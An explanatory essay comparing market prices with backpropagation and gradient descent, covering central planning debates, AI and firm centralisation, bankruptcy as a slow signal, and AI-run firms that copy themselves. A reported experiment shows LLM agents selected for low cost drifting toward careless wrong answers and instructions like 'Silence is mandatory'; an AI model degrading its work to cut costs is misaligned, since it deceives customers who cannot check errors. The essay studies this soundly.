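Suppose one firm turns natural gas into plastic and another moulds the plastic into boxes. The first firm makes 2√*x* units of plastic from *x* units of gas, so 4 units of gas give 4 units of plastic. The second firm makes 3 boxes from each unit of plastic and sells each box for $10. Backpropagation finds what a little more gas is worth by working back from the boxes.

| | Amount | Value of one more unit | Calculation |
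|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 12 | $10 | What customers pay |
| Plastic | 4 | $30 | 3 × $10 |
| Gas | 4 | $15 | ½ × $30 |

The ½ in the last row is the derivative of 2√*x*, 1/√*x*, evaluated at *x* = 4. At that point, a small extra amount of gas yields half that amount of plastic.

A competitive market arrives at the same figures. Box makers will pay up to $30 for a unit of plastic, and competition among them pushes the price up to that level. The plastic maker buys gas until a little more would cost as much as it adds to sales. If it stops at 4 units, gas must cost $15 a unit. The plastic maker doesn't need to know what boxes sell for, because the price of plastic reflects that.

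The match also holds when a firm improves its methods. If the plastic maker improves its process so that *x* units of gas give 2.01√*x* units of plastic, it earns an extra 60 cents, and the boxes made from the extra plastic are also worth 60 cents. A firm that adjusts its process to raise its own profit is therefore changing it in the way that gradient descent changes a network's parameters. Prices correspond to the derivatives that pass between a network's layers, so they don't fall to zero when the market settles, although each firm's gain from further changes does.

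Earlier work showed the match between prices and backpropagation for a single chain like this one. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) extended this result to markets where people trade many goods at once.

### When the match holds

The result requires a market in equilibrium, firms that maximise profit and are too small to influence prices, and output that changes smoothly as inputs change. Even then, a change in either the price or the derivative can cause the other to change. If a pipeline fault raised the price of gas to $30, the plastic maker would cut its use from 4 units to 1. At that level, a little more gas again adds exactly what it costs, so the derivative has risen to match the new price.

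Real supply chains also branch. A computer program can use the same number in two later steps, but a tonne of plastic can't go to both a box maker and a toy maker. A more general model, which appeared in 2026, handles this by letting each producer divide its output among several buyers. If *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share that goes to buyer *i*, *p*<sub>i</sub> the price that buyer pays and *p̄* the average price the seller gets, then the share changes at the rate

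d*s*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *s*<sub>i</sub>(*p*<sub>i</sub> − *p̄*).

Sellers send more plastic to the buyers who pay above the average, until all buyers pay the same. Biologists use this equation for natural selection, with reproductive success in place of price. The model also fits *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system learns from rewards. The price of a good corresponds to the expected total reward from the system's current situation onwards. But the model assumes that sellers adjust this way, and doesn't derive it from the behaviour of traders with limited budgets.

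### Profit-seeking as a climb

Describing a market's equilibrium doesn't explain how the market reaches it. In *The Invisible Hand as an Emergent Property*, Fabbri, Fiaschi and Ricci (2026) modelled firms that move gradually between industries. Each firm compares current profits in its own industry with those in similar ones and moves towards the higher profits. It moves faster if the difference is large and more slowly if moving is expensive. The firms don't plan ahead, and they expect today's profits to last.

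Together, these separate moves form a *gradient flow*, a continuous version of gradient descent, but here it goes uphill, increasing the logarithm of the economy's total consumption. Given the cost of moving, the economy always takes the steepest path, and from any starting point it ends at the allocation with the highest possible consumption.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, here between consumer goods, determines that allocation. If *σ* is 2, an industry twice as productive as another ends up with twice as many firms. If *σ* is 0.5, it ends up with 29% fewer, because people don't want much more of its product and fewer firms can supply it.

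A planner who directed every firm would choose the same final allocation, but might reach it faster or more slowly, because they would weigh the cost of moving against all the later benefits.

Fabbri and colleagues also examined more than 750,000 European firms. Between 2018 and 2023, profit rates in different industries moved closer together, as the model predicts, but labour productivity did not. The researchers think this is because capital moves between industries much more easily than workers do. In the main version of the model, workers move instantly, so its predictions for people displaced by AI would be too optimistic.

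### Where the likeness fails

A developer chooses the objective before training and can change it if the results are bad, but nobody chooses a market's objective. Fabbri and colleagues can treat total consumption as the quantity that rises partly because all the consumers in their model are identical. When incomes differ, the wishes of people with more money count for more in a market. Suppose a factory can make either a malaria drug for 1,000 people who can pay $5 each or a hair-loss drug for 100 people who can pay $80 each. The factory makes the hair-loss drug because it brings in $8,000, compared with $5,000 for the malaria drug.

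Wealth limits producers too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose AI systems in which simple programs bid for the right to act. The winner pays the previous winner and keeps any reward its action earns, and no program can bid more than it owns. A program that could earn 10 but owns 2 therefore loses to one that could earn only 5 but owns 6. Wealth there at least reflects past success, whereas people can also inherit it.

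Prices also leave out harm to people outside the trade. Suppose each unit of gas in the example costs $15 to supply and does another $15 of damage to the factory's neighbours. The firm should use only 1 unit, just as it would if gas cost $30. But it doesn't pay for the damage, so it uses 4. Similarly, a firm that automates a task has no reason to count the sales that other firms lose when its former workers spend less.

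A large firm can also distort the prices that guide everyone else. Suppose the only box maker sells 12 boxes at $10 each and would have to lower the price to $9.50 to sell 13. Its revenue would rise from $120 to $123.50, so the extra box is worth $9.50 to a customer but only $3.50 to the firm. The firm therefore makes too few boxes and buys too little plastic. A network's parameters don't earn profits of their own, so training has no equivalent of this problem.

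Firms also enter and leave the market, while gradient descent normally keeps the same set of parameters throughout training. Fabbri and colleagues hold the number of firms fixed and leave new entrants and finance to later research. A later training step can undo a bad one, but bankruptcy is harder to reverse because the firm's staff find other jobs and may take unwritten knowledge with them.

### Small steps and large jumps

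A derivative measures the effect of a small change, so it can mislead about a large one. Increasing the gas used from 4 units to 16 raises the output of plastic from 4 units to 8, which adds $120 to the value of the boxes. Multiplying the 12 extra units of gas by the derivative, $15 a unit, gives $180.

The error can also go the other way, when several changes are worth making only together. Suppose a region has no electric lorries and no fast chargers for them. Chargers alone would lose $20 million and lorries alone $30 million, but together they would earn $40 million. Each change looks like a mistake at current prices, and charging a lorry at a station that doesn't exist has no market price. Arthur's buyers get stuck in a similar way, because the technology that would be better with many users is worse for the first user.

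Gradient descent can also settle at a point where every small change makes things worse. Researchers sometimes deal with this by training many versions of a system and keeping the best. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by Gwern, gives an example from software. Engineers can test small variations of the interface through which one program uses another, but they can't run such tests on a whole ecosystem of programs. Amazon's cloud business depended on a change too large to test this way, which came when Jeff Bezos ordered that everything should have such an interface.

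Where no single boss has that authority, an entrepreneur can try to pay for all the changes at once. Suppose an investor could fund both the chargers and the lorries, with a 60% chance of earning $40 million and a 40% chance of losing $50 million. The expected gain is 0.6 × $40 million − 0.4 × $50 million = $4 million, so the investment is worthwhile. At a 50% chance of success, it would lose $5 million on average. The investor has to rely on a forecast, because nobody can tell from today's prices what the combination would earn.

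Finance also helps people with good ideas and little money, like the program that could earn 10 but owned only 2. Most start-ups fail, but the essay suggests that as a group they may work like *Thompson sampling*, a method that tries each option in proportion to how likely it seems to be the best. A few large successes can then pay for many failures.

Investors can't buy every change that a new use of AI may require. Someone who wanted to run a hospital largely with AI could pay for software, data and training, but not for a new licensing law. Markets are therefore likely to find uses of AI that fit existing arrangements sooner than uses that need firms, customers and regulators to change together. The valuations of close to $1 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic sought in 2026 show that investors will finance very large jumps, but they don't show that the investors' forecasts are right.

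### What a central planner cannot know

Economists have argued for a century about whether a central planner would be better placed to make the large jumps that a market may struggle with. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, trace the dispute to Ludwig von Mises. He argued in 1920 that without private ownership of factories and machines there would be no market prices for them, so a planner would have no way to compare one use of them with another.

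Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices by trial and error. If factories wanted 120 tonnes of steel at $500 a tonne and mills offered only 100, the board would raise the price until supply matched demand. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) points out that this was already an algorithm. It resembles gradient descent, with the gap between demand and supply in place of the derivative.

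Friedrich Hayek objected in 1945 that Lange had missed the main difficulty. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who know about particular circumstances, such as a lorry that will return half empty or a shop with spare stock. Some people can't put what they know into words. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) notes that some of the knowledge changes too quickly for a central office to use. Prices let people act on local knowledge without reporting it to anyone. If a mine floods and the price of tin rises, users of tin economise without having to know about the flood.

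Hayek's argument explains an advantage of markets but doesn't prove that unregulated markets work best. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* cites Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who interpret the market process Hayek described as an algorithm whose performance depends on institutions, competition and the kind of knowledge involved.

Faster computers weaken only part of the case against planning. Soviet mathematicians developed methods for finding an efficient plan, but a whole economy had far too many variables for their computers. Companies now routinely solve planning problems with millions of variables, such as where to send a fleet of cars. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Gwern's essay quotes, argues that they can do so because profit gives them a clear but narrow objective. The planner of a whole economy would also have to choose an objective,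 and people disagree about what it should be.

### Whether AI favours central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection because it can turn local knowledge into data that a firm can copy and send to headquarters, and because it lets headquarters process far more of that data. Their model compares a firm whose headquarters owns all the assets with one whose local managers own them.

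If managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, the firm does better when they own the assets. A café manager who owns the shop has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps more of the benefit. Once the knowledge can move, the advantage of coordination may matter more. Let *λ* be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain without headquarters. With *N* managers and a headquarters that can handle *K* of their units, central ownership is certain to be better if

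*λ* > (*N*/*K*)[1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)].

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and *α* is 0.2. If headquarters can handle only 25 of them, *λ* must exceed 4.8, so coordination has to make effort almost five times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, a *λ* of just over 1.2 is enough.

They cite retailing as early evidence. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store stocked. The four largest retailers' share of American sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

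The two companies illustrate the mechanism well, but the rise in concentration is much weaker evidence. Nearly all of it happened before modern AI, and mergers or cheap imports could have caused it. A large company may also still let its local managers decide. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that people may keep an advantage in rare situations, and that laws or customers may require a human decision. They also point out that local control can be better in turbulent periods, when quick reactions matter most.

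People may also have reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The football cutters in Sialkot told owners that a useful die didn't work, because using it would have lowered their pay. An AI system that read every document in the factory would have learned only what the cutters were willing to report. Better sensors might have shown that the die worked, but a supplier's lowest acceptable price or a worker's plan to resign leaves less evidence.

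### Bankruptcy as a slow test

Even a firm that plans everything internally has to sell its products in a market. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) treats both markets and company hierarchies as ways societies process information. The economist Herbert Simon imagined a visitor from Mars who would see organisations as green areas covering most of the landscape and market transactions as red lines between them.

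*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* explains this mixture as two levels of optimisation. Managers inside a firm use fast methods and imperfect targets, such as the number of daily users. The threat of bankruptcy acts on the firm from outside. It works slowly, but it depends on whether the firm can cover its costs. If managers chase the wrong target for long enough, the firm fails and others take its place.

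The essay compares this with an AI system that learned to play capture the flag in a video game. Each of 30 agents learned quickly from points scored during a match, but an agent can collect points and still help its team lose. To correct for this, the researchers also compared the agents by how often they won, and replaced weak ones with modified copies of better ones.

Bankruptcy alone would be a very poor learning signal, because a firm makes millions of decisions over many years and its survival or failure reveals almost nothing about which of them were good. The essay compares this with reinforcement learning. On the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, a method that builds a model of its surroundings can succeed after as few as 10 attempts, while standard methods may still struggle after 10,000. The model-building method needs so much computation, however, that it works only on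 simple problems.

Firms get more feedback than this suggests, because they see sales and profits every day. Bankruptcy is also a less reliable test than the essay implies by calling it a "ground truth", because it shows whether a firm can pay its bills, not whether the firm benefits anyone. A factory that poisons a river may survive because it doesn't pay for the damage, and a failing company may survive on government aid. The essay acknowledges that some large firms last because they are monopolies or have captured their regulators.

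Markets may also act too slowly to keep AI in check. A firm with two years' cash can follow a harmful plan for that long before it runs out of money. In that time, a retailer with a bad strategy will mostly lose its owners' money, but an AI system that acts much faster than people could do damage that bankruptcy wouldn't undo.

### Firms that can copy themselves

Evolution needs variation, selection and replication. Firms differ and some fail, but according to the essay they can't replicate. If they could, the best-run company of 50 years ago might have filled the economy with improved copies of itself. But a new division may lack what made its parent successful, because the parent's methods depended on particular people. Large differences in efficiency between firms therefore persist for years.

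The claim is a little too strong, since Mrs. Fields Cookies copied much of its founders' method into software and ran it in every shop. But people still had to bake the cookies. A firm whose managers and workers were all AI systems could copy nearly everything. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies run by AI agents that can create as many copies of themselves as their money allows. Companies that give control to unreliable agents run out of money, so selection favours the others.

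Copying firms exactly would make selection much more powerful. Suppose each round of copying the best firms raises average efficiency by 1%. If a round takes 20 years, efficiency rises by about 0.5% in a decade. If it takes a month, efficiency more than triples in a decade, provided improvements don't become harder to find. What counts as efficient would depend on which costs firms had to pay.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which populations of 20 AI agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same Claude model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents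 never learned the payment rules or how well they had done.

| | Market that fined wrong answers 500 | Market that charged 1 per token written | No market, random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Accuracy, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |

The second market paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Agents that showed less of their working were cheaper to run but made more mistakes. By the end, their instructions included phrases such as "Silence is mandatory". The last column suggests that rewording alone tended to make agents more accurate, though that change was not statistically significant, and selection for low cost more than reversed it.

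The agents were still changing when the experiment ended. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent in the second market was still losing 60 units a round, so a longer run might have produced shorter answers. In eight of the ten runs of that market, all surviving agents descended from one original agent.

Real customers would stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers wrote the payment rules themselves and tested only one model on one task. The result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check, such as legal research or financial advice. In such work, cheap and careless AI firms could spread without anyone intending to deceive. A fine for errors prevented the problem in the first market, but fines only work if someone can detect the errors.

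### Whether better bargaining would protect people

AI agents might also become better than people at reaching agreements. Two AI alignment researchers have debated what a market of such agents would be like. One began with mathematical results about decision-makers that nobody can exploit through a cycle of trades. Someone who would pay a dollar each time to swap tea for coffee, coffee for cocoa and cocoa for tea could lose money for ever. Someone who avoids all such cycles and never passes up a guaranteed gain behaves as though pursuing a single consistent goal. The researcher argued that markets avoid these cycles but can pass up guaranteed gains.

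Suppose an outsider offers two deals to a pair of firms. The first would cost firm A $1 million and earn firm B $3 million, and the second would do the reverse. If the firms consider the deals separately and each can veto a deal that harms it, firm A vetoes the first and firm B vetoes the second. Yet accepting both would leave each firm $2 million better off.

The other researcher replied that intelligent traders wouldn't miss such an opportunity. They would accept the deals as a package, or the winner would compensate the loser. A group of sufficiently capable AI agents would then behave much like one agent with a goal, even if today's markets don't. The first researcher largely agreed about ideal traders, but maintained that real systems, from bacteria to financial markets, are often hard to exploit even though they have no single goal.

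The reply is convincing for agents that can trust each other's promises, but that condition is hard to meet. Like the two hospitals with the outdated records system, human firms often fail to agree even when all of them would gain. AI agents might do better if they could inspect each other's instructions or sign contracts that a computer enforces.

Neither position implies that the agents would care about people outside the bargain. Suppose each of the two deals would also do $5 million of damage to a nearby town. Firms that bargained badly would reject both deals, while firms that bargained well would accept them, gaining $4 million between them and leaving the town $10 million worse off. The residents could offer the firms more than $4 million to refuse, but only if they had the money, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would have less of it once AI did most of the work. If the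 law made the firms pay for the damage, they would turn down both deals however well they bargained.
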